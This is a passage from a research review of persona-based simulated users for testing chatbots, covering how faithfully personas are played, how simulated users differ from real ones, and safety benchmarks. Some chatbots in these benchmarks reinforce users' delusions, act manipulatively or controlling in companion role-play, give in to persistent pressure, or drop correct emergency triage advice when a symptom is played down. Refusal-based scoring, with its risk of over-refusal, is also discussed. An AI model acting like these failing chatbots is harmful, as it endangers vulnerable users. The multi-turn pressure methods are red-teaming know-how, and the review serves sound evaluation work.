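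They do not report how often this happened. Even a few refusals matter in a safety test, because they remove particular kinds of users. If the software discards conversations that fail to start, users with an intellectual disability will be missing from the results, and the failure rate will not show this. The accountant's temperament is probably rare in Nemotron-Personas to begin with.

### Evidence that profiles do steer behaviour

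Li and colleagues tested their MatrAIx personas on ten behavioural attributes in each of four settings: surveys, chatbots, websites and apps. For each combination, five personas had one form of the attribute in their profile and five had the opposite. A judge model then decided whether the first five showed the behaviour and the other five suppressed it. The simulated users' behaviour matched their profiles in 366 of 400 trials (91.5%), with the lowest rate in apps. A model that ignored the profiles and always behaved the same way would have matched in 200, so the profiles had a large effect.

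Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPersonaBench*, made the test harder by hiding the trait among hundreds of others in a full profile and never mentioning it in the task. The benchmark has 2,460 tasks and covers 867 traits. A vegan persona, for example, has to choose dinner in four ways:

1. In a survey, it picks one of four dishes in each of three questions. Two dishes in each question contain meat, so random choices would all be vegan only one time in eight.
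2. In a chat, an assistant keeps tempting it with animal products, for instance by suggesting "just one salmon night".
3. On a restaurant website, it fills a shopping cart.
4. In a desktop app, it places an order by mouse and keyboard.

Simple programs do about four fifths of the checks, such as checking the contents of the cart, without a judge model. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of the tasks, and the weakest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, passed 50.5%. The 20 models are newer and mostly stronger than those in *The Chameleon's Limit*, which may explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Each task in the benchmark uses a persona who has the trait, so a model that would have ordered the curry anyway also passes. MatrAIx's pairs of opposites guard against this.

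The same persona often passes in one setting and fails in another. Of the 140 scenarios that exist in all four settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 80 to 89% in each setting but only 64% in all four, and GPT-5.6 Luna passed 38% in all four. Chat was the lowest-scoring setting for 15 of the 20 models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the assistant, to which many simulated users gave way. This matters for safety tests because a persona who distrusts doctors is of little use if it starts trusting them after two friendly messages.

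Combining traits is harder still. One persona is a programmer who writes no comments, indents by two spaces and hardly handles errors, and the code has to show all three habits. GPT-6 Luna passed 74% of the tasks with one trait and 46% of those with several. The drop may not be caused by traits interfering with each other, since a model with a 74% chance of following each of three traits independently would follow all three only 41% of the time. Whatever the cause, a simulated user will often fail to show part of its profile.

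Huang and colleagues also ran two models three times on every task. Overall pass rates hardly changed between runs, but two runs of the same task gave the same verdict only 74 to 92% of the time, depending on the model and setting. A tester can therefore trust the overall pass rate from a single run far more than its result for any one persona.

### Following one trait and differing as a whole person

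A trait affects behaviour only when it is relevant to the task, so a profile can steer behaviour strongly in one task and leave simulated users much alike in another. MatrAIx's results include both cases. In a task with the financial platform OpenBB, a persona's level of trust was relevant, and the trust groups differed in the same order with all three models that played them. In another task, personas asked a chatbot for a meal plan and then stated how likely they were to follow it. Li and colleagues tested 82 attributes with GPT-5.5 playing the personas, and none had a statistically significant effect after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

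Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured both effects on the same 14,000 personas. They built each persona from a European Social Survey respondent's country, nine facts such as age and health, and answers to 21 questions about values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered, as these personas, 15 other survey questions that the real respondents had also answered.

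The profiles had more influence on the models than the same facts have on people. Among the real respondents, the profile explained 19% of the variation in answers. The variation that it produced in the simulated answers was 3.2 times as large with Gemini and 2.4 times as large with GPT-5-mini. But the simulated answers to the 15 questions varied in only about five independent ways, compared with nearly ten for the real ones. (Changeable or careless answers also raise the human figure.)

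The models seem to rely most on the profile item closest in meaning to the question. On a question about personal responsibility for the climate, the importance of caring for nature accounted for 62% of the profile's effect on GPT-5-mini's answers. It accounted for 25% of the effect on people's answers, which depended most on country. Where no item was a close match, the models' answers could be nearly uniform. For example, 89% of GPT-5-mini's personas said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of real people. One in five real people had no interest at all, compared with about one in 1,000 simulated answers.

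Real people with identical profiles differ because of everything the profile leaves out. Asking a persona the same question again does not reproduce these differences. When Suchecki and Florès ran 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's personas three times, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that their profiles don't explain. Making the model more random would increase that figure, but Bang and colleagues found that this mostly adds noise.

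### How many users are in a test of 10,000 personas?

For the assistant that gives advice about sleep, a simulated user's behaviour might depend on only three things in the profile: whether the person drinks at night (two values), trust in doctors (three) and openness about private matters (four). In that case, the 10,000 personas would amount to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 kinds of user, however much they differ in jobs, home towns and hobbies. If the personas were evenly spread, there would be about 417 of each kind.

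Survey researchers have a standard formula for samples in which people come in similar groups:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC)

Here *n* is the number of personas and *m* the number in each group. The ICC now measures how similar the outcomes are within a kind of user, instead of within repeated runs of one persona. If it is 0.3, an invented but plausible value, the 10,000 personas are worth

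10,000 / (1 + 416 × 0.3) ≈ 80 independent users.

At an ICC of 0.3, a million personas of the same 24 kinds would also be equivalent to about 80 independent ones, because the effective number cannot exceed 24/0.3. If the ICC is 0.05, the 10,000 personas are equivalent to about 460.

This makes the estimated failure rate less precise. If 15% of the conversations are unsafe, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points with 10,000 independent users, but about 8 points with 80. Even 8 points is optimistic, because the formula treats the 24 kinds as a random sample of the kinds of people who use the assistant. If the assistant fails only with a kind of person missing from the collection, adding more personas from that collection will not reveal the failure.

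The effective number also depends on the model that plays the personas. At the average prices in AgentPersonaBench, 10,000 tasks would cost about $80 with GPT-6 Luna and $8,700 with GPT-6 Astra. A tester with a fixed budget can run about a hundred times as many personas with Luna, but Luna passed only 60% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 82% for Astra. Before choosing, the tester could run 200 personas three times with each model, for about $530 in total, and compare how much of the variation in behaviour comes from the personas.

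## Are simulated users more articulate and polite than real ones?

In most comparisons, simulated users are more polite than real people and explain what they want more fully. The size of the gap depends on the model that simulates them, and a few models err in the opposite direction.

Simulated users can be too articulate for two reasons. The collection may consist mostly of educated people who are comfortable with computers, as in Persona Hub, where experts now make up nearly all the personas. Or the model may write well no matter whom it plays. Given a lorry driver who left school at 16 and hates typing, it may still open with "Hi there! I was hoping you could help me with my sleep." Weighting the personas can correct the first problem but does little about the second, which affects every persona.

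### The same shopping tasks with people and with a model

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave people and a language model the same 18 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves the customers of an online shop. In one task, the customer regrets buying a 500 ml water bottle and wants a bigger one. The participants lived in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each did four tasks. GPT-4o was the tested agent in every conversation and also played the simulated users. The researchers removed names and character traits from the instructions, so the comparison shows how GPT-4o writes as a customer without an assigned persona.

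Simulated users included politeness markers such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for human participants. The highest rate in any human group was 24.0%, among speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) aged 55 or over. Simulated users also asked questions about twice as often as people did, but their messages were similar in length, averaging 13.4 words compared with 11 to 15 across the human groups.

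Conversations with real and simulated users also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who had caused each failure. Real users caused 62% of the failures in their conversations, and the tested model caused 24%. Simulated users caused 40% of the failures in theirs, and the tested model caused 49%. Real users misunderstood the task or did only part of it, while GPT-4o, playing the user, followed its instructions more closely.

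### For whom the simulated results are wrong

To find out how well simulated users predict results with real ones, Seshadri and colleagues first sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels. The tested model had attempted each task five times with a simulated user, and the levels correspond to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 successes. They then calculated

calibration error = *w*₁ × |*h*₁ − *s*₁| + … + *w*₆ × |*h*₆ − *s*₆|,

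where *h* is the success rate with people at a level, *s* is the success rate with simulated users, and *w* is the level's share of the human conversations. An error of 0 would mean that the two rates agree at every level. For the American participants, the gaps were largest at the hardest level (31% success with people, 0% with simulated users) and at the fourth (39% and 60%).

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error, in percentage points |
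|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |

Some of this error would appear even if the simulated users were perfect. The hardest tasks are those the tested model failed in all five attempts, and a sixth might well have succeeded. But this applies equally to every group, so it does not explain why the error is so much larger for AAVE speakers. With three tasks at each level, the overall simulated success rate is 50%, which almost exactly matches the real rate for speakers of Standard American English but is about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 55 or over, the two groups were 19 points apart, though only 22 AAVE speakers of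 that age took part.

The difference between the dialect groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. Politeness and message length cannot explain it, since the two groups were nearly identical on both measures. With AAVE speakers, the tested model chose the right action but got its details wrong in 39% of tasks, compared with 25% for the other group, which could mean that it misread what they wrote. The study does not identify which words or constructions caused the trouble.

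### Short answers, hedging and anger

An average of 13 words can hide a lot of variation, because people mix long messages with very short ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States for all 165 τ-bench tasks, which include airline bookings as well as shopping. They compared them with 31 models in the role of the customer. For GPT-4o, the gaps were large:

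| Share of user messages that … | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a politeness marker | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| hedge ("maybe", "I think") | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change course ("instead", "let's try") | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When the tested model asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and thanked the tested model for its help at the end. GPT-4o needed three messages for the whole task, compared with the person's eight.

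Zhou and colleagues also report that real users make more accusations ("This is ridiculous"), while simulated users look for another way forward. In one booking task, the tested model kept getting the trip wrong. The real user repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised for its own uncertainty and agreed to have three bags added to a trip it had not asked about.

The evidence on anger is weaker than such examples suggest. The researchers counted words from fixed lists and did not check whether an angry word followed a mistake by the tested model. On a subset of 50 tasks, words for emotion or frustration appeared in 1.3% of people's messages and 1.3% of those from GPT-5-mini, another simulated user. The human participants were paid to act out a stranger's booking problem, so they had little reason to be angry. The study also dropped conversations that a judge model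 rated as poor role play, which may have removed some of the least cooperative participants.

The difference is clearer in customer complaints. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used customer service conversations from Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform, and had models write the customer's side. The real customers often sounded strongly negative, while the simulated ones were more polite and mostly neutral or positive.

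Cooperative simulated customers can make the tested model look better. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, it completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models used to simulate users produced a higher success rate than people did, an effect the study calls "easy mode". Simulated users do not always have this effect. In *Lost in Simulation*, they made the hardest tasks look harder than they were with people. Several small models trained to imitate users also lowered the success rate, apparently because they could not follow their instructions. One of them, UserLM-8b, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

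### Ordinary chatbot conversations

People who chat with a bot for their own purposes write differently from participants in a study. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, including mental health, nutrition and job applications. They summarised what each user wanted and had simulated users pursue the same goal with GPT-4o mini. They told some simulated users only to be "a human user" and gave others a short persona made for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes.

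| User | Words per conversation | Error rate in a grammar check | Difference from real users in what they disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real people** | 150 | 9.2 | 0 |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3, no persona | 309 | 2.0 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, persona | 412 | 2.0 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, no persona | 418 | 2.1 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, persona | 524 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, no persona | 659 | 9.9 | 58.0 |
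| GPT-5.2, persona | 2,102 | 6.5 | 91.5 |

The ordinary models wrote between two and fourteen times as much as real people. They praised the chatbot more, expressed joy more often, and volunteered more about their relationships, past and plans. The last column compares how often users reveal each kind of personal information, and adding a persona made the gap between simulated and real users much larger for all three models. If the profile mentions a daughter and a planned trip to Spain, the model tends to bring them up, whether or not a real person with the same question would. The terse persona in *PersonaChatBench* did almost the reverse and left most of its needs unstated, so testers cannot assume that simulated users always err in the same direction.

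Spelling and grammar are a weaker sign of a simulated user than they used to be. An automatic checker found about as many errors in GPT-5.2's writing without a persona as in real people's, though it may have counted different things in each.

UserLM, which was trained on real users' messages from the WildChat collection, came closest to real users on most measures, but it had two advantages. Some of the 1,000 conversations also come from WildChat, and the software regenerated any UserLM message that had fewer than 3 or more than 25 words. The comparison also leaves out people who gave up early, because Liu and colleagues kept only conversations with at least four user messages on a single task.

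### Disagreeing with the chatbot

Users can be polite and still disagree with a chatbot. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. GPT-6 Luna wrote a simulated version of the user's next message, and a judge model checked whether the real and simulated replies disputed what the chatbot had said.

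Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both. It was therefore more argumentative than real people overall, but being contradicted made no difference to it. The study measures this as

stance gap = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points,

where a negative value means that the simulated user reacts less to a challenge than real people do.

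Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. After the chatbot endorsed a view, Luna pushed back in 16% of cases where the judge considered the chatbot's position correct and in 58% of cases where it did not. Real users pushed back in 7% and 12%, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

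A test of sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear, needs a user who holds on to a mistaken belief. A simulated user who argues mostly when the chatbot is wrong tests whether the chatbot accepts a valid correction, which is a different and easier task.

Two other models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, reacted to a challenge about as strongly as real users did, but they pushed back far too often in general, with Sonnet disputing half of all challenges. These results come from 200 conversations. Some real users respond to a challenge by leaving, which simulated users rarely do. The judge model was from the same family as Luna, and a second alternative judge found a stance gap near zero, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

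### Tested and untested causes

Researchers often blame the training that makes a language model a helpful, inoffensive assistant. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute the missing anger to this training, but they did not test the idea, for instance by having the same model play customers before and after the training. *PersonaFactory* blames the conversations that models learn from, many of which are synthetic and written in one tidy style. This is also a conjecture. Cheerful profiles may contribute in some tests, but they cannot explain the politeness in τ-bench, where the simulated users had no profile.

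The effect of instructions has been easier to study, and several experiments did so directly:

- **Less politeness.** Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use polite words at most once or twice in a conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. With only five attempts per task, some would have moved anyway.
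- **A nationality.** They also gave the simulated user a name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The error fell by 7.9 points for India and rose by 8.6 for Kenya. The messages contained no obvious signs of either country.
- **A more difficult character.** Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after mistakes. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, still well above the 11% for people on those tasks. Hedging doubled to twice the human rate, and emotional words became rarer. Overall, the simulated user resembled people less than before.
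- **Limited knowledge.** Huang suspected that Luna corrects people because it knows too much, and told it to use only what the user had shown. It then corrected its own side less often, but it disputed mistaken challenges as often as before. Too much knowledge can therefore be only part of the explanation.

Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's general ability and how closely it resembled real users, except in the GPT series. Training on real messages brought UserLM close to real people in open conversation, but it did worse than most ordinary models on the τ-bench tasks.

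### Safety failures that fluent users may hide

Suppose that a chatbot overlooks a risk in 5% of conversations where the user describes it in full sentences and in 30% where the user is terse. If 30% of real users are terse, it overlooks

0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 5% = 12.5%

of the risks. If only 1% of the simulated users are terse, the test reports about 5.3%. These numbers are invented, but the gap in short messages between GPT-4o and real people is about that large.

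Someone who types "cant do this anymore" may be frustrated with a tax form or suicidal. A simulated user would probably say which, so the chatbot would not have to ask. A chatbot may also misread slang or dialect, missing a drug's street name or taking a joke for a threat, but a test where everyone writes standard English will not reveal those mistakes. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request twice might give in after the fifth insult, or it might start lecturing a frightened person who swears at it. The test will not reveal either problem if the simulated user apologises and changes the subject.

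None of the comparisons above shows such a failure directly, because they measured completed orders and bookings, or how users write and react, rather than how often a chatbot put someone in danger. The closest evidence, the lower success rate with AAVE speakers, comes from shopping tasks. Kempermann and colleagues found that answers became safer when the question included personal facts. Simulated users volunteer many such facts, so they may make a chatbot look safer than it is with real users. But fluency could also expose failures, since a long, sympathetic backstory might persuade a chatbot to help where a blunt request would not.

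Developers of safety tests are aware of the problem. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle mental health conversations, had clinicians rate simulated conversations for realism. It warns against drawing conclusions from the ratings because clinicians may be most familiar with talk therapy, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

A direct test would give a chatbot the same disclosure in different styles and compare the replies. That requires a way to change how a message sounds without changing what it asks for.

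### PersonaFactory: a separate layer for typing style

*PersonaFactory* was built for roughly this purpose, though it is mainly used to produce training data. Each of its 743,010 profiles has two layers. The background layer covers age, occupation, education, native language and comfort with technology. The style layer describes how the person types, including capitalization, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations, typos, message structure and greetings, and adds a few personal quirks and a sample message. About two fifths of the personas leave out final punctuation, and almost a quarter write everything in lowercase.

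The software takes an existing user message, often a real one from WildChat, finds a suitable persona, and has a language model rewrite the message in that persona's style, leaving code, numbers, links and quotations unchanged. A model then writes new chatbot replies to the rewritten messages. The result is about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages.

Messages reflect a persona's writing style much more often when the profile includes a separate style layer. When the rewriting model received a one-sentence description like those in Persona Hub, a judge model found the persona's style in 5.5% of the messages, barely more than the 3.1% without any persona. With the full PersonaFactory profile, it found the style in 69.2%. Only 1.4% of the 200,000 personas in Persona Hub's first release describe how the person writes, so a model playing any of the others has to use its own style.

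Across all conversations, the judge model found that 67.1% of the rewritten messages adopted the style and 96.6% kept the request. But under a stricter check, only 74.0% made exactly the same request, while 18.5% added something, 4.1% left something out and 3.5% changed the scope. An added detail could make an answer dangerous, so a safety tester would want to use only the messages that passed the stricter check.

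Rewriting made synthetic messages more like real users' typing. The share that began with a lowercase letter rose from 0.5% to 43%, past the 27% among real users, and the share without final punctuation rose from 3% to 47%, compared with 55% among real users. In a small study with 11 responses, human raters judged 59% of the rewritten messages and 71% of the real ones to be written by humans.

The lowercase figure also shows that the rewriting can go too far. Greetings, slang and emoji appeared several times as often in the rewritten messages as in real ones. Judge models asked which of two messages a real person had typed more often picked the imitation. The production judge picked messages rewritten with a style layer in 68% of cases and the real originals in 18%. *PersonaFactory* rightly takes this as a sign of exaggerated casualness rather than realism. It is also a good reason not to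 have a judge model decide which simulated users are lifelike. Limiting each message to two such markers made the rewrites more natural but weakened the style, and the released conversations were produced without that limit.

### Who and what is still missing

The collection reduces one skew but keeps much of the other, towards young and educated people. Nearly half of its personas (48.3%) have high digital fluency, only 7.9% have low fluency, and many are students or technology workers. Like the United States version of Nemotron-Personas, it has no minors. The developers consider simulating minors unethical, and excluding them is defensible.

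The developers worked harder to prevent stereotypes. In early versions, the typical Swiss persona was a watchmaker or a software engineer, and Eastern Europeans and Asians worked in farming too often, so the program now draws occupation independently of region. The instructions also rule out any quirk that would suit most people of the same region, gender or education. A judge model flagged only 0.2% of profiles for more than trivial stereotyping, but it read one profile at a time, so it could not detect a habit that the generating models gave to nearly every older or less educated persona. The style layer is especially vulnerable to this because the models derive it from age, education, fluency and native language. The differences between personas from countries that share a language do not match those among real users, and nobody has checked whether the dialects in the messages are authentic.

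The lack of terse users is the most serious gap for the failures discussed above. Rewrites for personas who write long messages were about 1.56 times as long as the originals, while those for personas who write short messages were typically the same length as the originals (a median ratio of 1.00). The software rejects any rewrite less than half as long as the original, since it may have lost part of the request. A rewrite can therefore remove the capital letters from a worried paragraph about chest pain and add a typo, but it will not shorten the paragraph to "chest hurts".

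These users also cannot get angry at what a chatbot does, because the style layer has no field for mood and every follow-up message is a rewrite of an existing one. If a new reply does not lead naturally to the next message, the software changes the reply.

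## What have safety tests with generated personas found?

Safety tests with generated personas have found that chatbots fail more often as conversations get longer, and that some failures appear only with a particular kind of user. Hardly anyone has directly tested whether a more varied set of personas exposes more failures, so this is much less certain.

Safety tests have made almost no use of the large persona collections. Among recent preprints, no safety test seems to take its users directly from Persona Hub or Nemotron-Personas. *PersonaEval* uses 50 Nemotron personas for each application, but it measures their satisfaction rather than safety. Li and colleagues built MatrAIx to test products and list red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) as future work. They also want stronger validation against long-term human data before anyone uses simulated behaviour to assess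 safety.

Testers may also write new personas because it is easier than using an existing collection. A tester who needs users with suicidal thoughts, for example, would have to search through many irrelevant profiles, such as those of chemists and football fans, and then add details missing from the relevant ones.

### How CompanionSafe builds its users

*CompanionSafe* tests companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend, confidant or romantic partner. It covers 13 kinds of harm from an earlier study of such relationships. Some, such as hate speech and encouraging self-harm, can occur with any chatbot, while others, such as manipulation, control and infidelity (for example, declaring love for somebody else), require a relationship. Claude Opus 5 split the 13 kinds into 135 specific behaviours, and the researchers checked each one.

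The personas come from a schema of 23 attributes with 170 permitted values, covering demographics, state of mind and social circumstances:

1. **Select.** For each kind of harm, GPT-4o picks the attributes and values most likely to bring out the harmful behaviour, with no more than four values per attribute.
2. **Combine.** A program combines these values into 39,000 candidates.
3. **Filter.** GPT-4o removes contradictions, such as a married schoolchild, but has instructions to keep people who are merely unusual. This leaves 20,725.
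4. **Draw.** The program draws 100 candidates at random for each kind of harm, or 1,300 in total.
5. **Write.** GPT-4o turns each combination into a short profile.

The filter removed 47% of the candidates. Either combining values freely produces a lot of impossible people, or GPT-4o was stricter than its instructions.

The first step also leaves gender unstated for 1,200 of the 1,300 personas. The 100 with a stated gender are all in the hate speech group. If gender comes up with any of the others, the language model has to fill it in, which can reintroduce stereotypes.

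GPT-4o then invents a companion to suit each persona and a two-sentence situation that leads up to the behaviour under test. Gemini 3.8 Flash plays the persona, and the tested model plays the companion. The judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, labels a conversation unsafe if any reply shows the behaviour, even if later replies are better. In a sample of 390 conversations, it labelled 18.65% unsafe, compared with 17.27% for human annotators.

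### Results for ten models

The researchers ran all 1,300 settings at four conversation lengths, counted in turns (one user message and one reply). The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations.

| Tested model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24 | 3.50 | 5.09 | 5.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49 | 6.98 | 8.21 | 8.12 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.73 | 8.42 | 10.13 | 9.62 |
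| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.72 | 6.93 | 8.44 | 9.86 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63 | 10.30 | 14.78 | 18.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.00 | 20.14 | 27.44 | 32.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.02 | 25.55 | 32.76 | 38.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.93 | 35.08 | 44.05 | 49.84 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.18 | 39.70 | 48.59 | 51.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02 | 40.49 | 51.30 | 57.91 |
| **Average** | **9.80** | **19.71** | **25.08** | **28.14** |

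The average depends heavily on the choice of models. At seven turns, the five safest average about 10% and the other five 46%.

Some increase with length is inevitable, because every reply is another chance to fail. If each reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, the rate at seven turns would be

1 − 0.902⁷ ≈ 51%.

The measured 28% is much lower, so the failures are concentrated in certain models and settings, and many conversations stay safe however long the user persists. A single-message test would still miss most of the failures, because only 16% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations had their first unsafe reply in the first turn. In 44% of them, it came after the third turn.

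A model with a low overall failure rate can also fail often on one topic. GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 3.8% of conversations on average across the four lengths, but in 27% of those about infidelity. How much this matters is debatable, because the failure rate gives an unfaithful companion the same weight as one that encourages suicide.

### Why 28% is not a rate for real users

Almost every step of *CompanionSafe* makes failures more likely than they would be in ordinary use. GPT-4o chooses attributes that should expose the harm and writes a situation around them. The simulated user is told which behaviour the test targets and instructed to keep up the pressure when the companion deflects, reassures or calms things down.

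The companion characters also affect the results. GPT-4o invents them from instructions that suggest characters such as a possessive lover or a "dangerous but attractive figure", and the tested model is instructed to stay in character. A model that becomes controlling while playing a possessive lover is therefore partly following instructions. The failure can still matter because people create such characters on companion platforms, but its frequency in the test depends on how many possessive lovers GPT-4o invented.

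Researchers cannot weight the 28% to get a rate for real users unless they know how many real users are in each situation and how hard they push.

The choice of the model that plays the personas also has a large effect. The researchers compared four candidates on the same 130 settings, with the same three tested models and the same judge:

| Model playing the user | Unsafe, all three tested models | Unsafe, GPT-4o mini as tested model |
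|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.65% | 46.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.21% | 36.72% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.08% | 23.08% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.13% | 11.54% |

The failure rate varied by a factor of 3.6 depending on which model played the same personas. The researchers chose Gemini 3.8 Flash for the main test because it produced the highest rate. That is sensible for finding failures, but it is another reason not to treat the result as an estimate of how common they are. Gemini 3.8 Flash also followed its profiles best in AgentPersonaBench, so some of the difference may come from more faithful role-play and not only from stronger pressure on the tested model.

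Other testers choose models for similar qualities. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a trial of seven models in which the winner stayed in character and seldom refused a risky topic or broke off to recommend a helpline. Huang and colleagues advise testers to state which model played the personas and to repeat the test with models from other families.

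Ordinary pressure can be enough to make a chatbot withdraw correct medical advice. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated patients messaged three medical triage chatbots already in use over WhatsApp. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly treated a symptom as an emergency, but withdrew its advice when the simulated patient played the symptom down without adding any medical information. Real patients play down symptoms too, so this failure is worrying even though nobody knows how often it happens.

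There is also some evidence that failures found with personas resemble real ones. *CompanionSafe* trained a detector on the unsafe simulated conversations and tested it on two sets of real conversations with companion chatbots. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe replies that a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Training raised the score from 30 to 59 on one set and from 27 to 42 on the other. The detector scored 77 on new simulated conversations, so what it learned carried over to real ones only in part.

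### Personality, delusion and medical history

Three other tests build their users very differently, and the results suggest that it matters a great deal which attribute a tester varies.

*SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) varied only the simulated users' personality, setting each of the Big Five traits to high or low to create 32 personas. Mistral 7B, a small model, played these personas in 6,300 conversations with seven older models, which acted as a general chatbot, a financial adviser or a medical adviser. As in *CompanionSafe*, the simulated users tried to provoke harm, and the tested models failed more often in longer conversations.

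Overall, 6.69% of conversations were harmful. Extraversion made the largest difference of any single trait, but the rate only rose from 5.85% when the trait was low to 7.51% when it was high. Topic mattered far more, with a rate of 14.1% for sexual content and 3.0% for misinformation.

The persona with all five traits set to high reached 13.33%, twice the average, but this could be luck. Each personality had only about 28 opening questions, which all seven models received, for a total of about 197 conversations. Suppose that the outcomes for one question have a correlation of 0.3 across the models. By the formula for people in similar groups, the 197 conversations are then worth about

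197 / (1 + 6 × 0.3) ≈ 70

independent ones. With so few, the highest of 32 personalities would come out near 13% by chance even if personality had no effect.

The weak result also does not prove that personality is unimportant, since Mistral 7B may not have acted out the traits very well. The safest persona was high in extraversion and low in every other trait. Jindal and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that it asked for harmful things so bluntly that the tested models detected the intent.

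*Lost in Delusion* varied the test user's belief. The researchers collected 40 public accounts of chatbots reinforcing people's delusions, from news reports, court documents and the people affected. Claude Opus 4.6 recombined features of these cases into the 30 personas that the clinically trained co-author reviewed. Each persona believes the chatbot is conscious or godlike, depends on it emotionally, or believes they have received a spiritual revelation.

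Every persona also has a second version with the same distress but no delusion. Both versions start with the same small talk, and in the last four of 16 turns both disclose self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone. Because distress occurs both with and without the delusion, this design avoids the problem of two traits that always appear together.

The difference was large for some of the six tested models. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B pointed the distressed user towards help in 37.2% of its replies, but in only 8.3% when the user was also delusional. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost unaffected and suggested help more often when the user was also delusional.

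The weaker models had detected the distress. When the researchers asked them to assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of these turns with a delusion and at least 94% without one. But assessing distress first did little to protect delusional users. The models endorsed the delusions less when the researchers asked them to check for delusional beliefs and then write themselves advice on how to respond.

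The two versions of a conversation can still diverge, since the simulated user reacts to what the chatbot says, but the main result held when the researchers adjusted for differences in wording. A more basic uncertainty is whether the delusions were recognisable, because two raters with clinical training agreed only moderately with the intended labels (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

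U-SafeBench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, varies users' medical and criminal history and has no simulated conversations. Each of its 157 profiles names a condition such as depression or pregnancy, or a criminal record such as arson. The tested model receives a profile with one of 1,507 requests that would be harmless from most people, and its safety score is the share of these requests that it refuses. The benchmark also pairs 429 other requests with harmless profiles to check that the model does not simply refuse everything.

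The 18 models refused 18.6% of the harmful requests on average, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models did much better with criminal records (42.7% for illegal or unethical activities) than with risks to physical health (10.3%), and this pattern may have lasted longer than the scores.

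Refusal is a crude standard for some of these requests, such as one from a person with depression who wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita. An assistant that placed the order but mentioned the risks of alcohol would probably fail the test, though many people would prefer it to one that refused.

As in *Lost in Delusion*, the models often had the relevant information but did not act on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose to 83.5% when In and colleagues asked it to first work out what it should avoid with each user. It also became slightly more helpful to harmless users. The same step raised the average score of 15 models only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

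### Do more varied personas find more failures?

These tests show that the right persona can expose a failure that others miss, but not that variety in itself helps. Testing OLMo-3-7B with thirty personas with delusions, a narrow group, probably revealed more about the model than adding a million more expert personas with varied hobbies would have.

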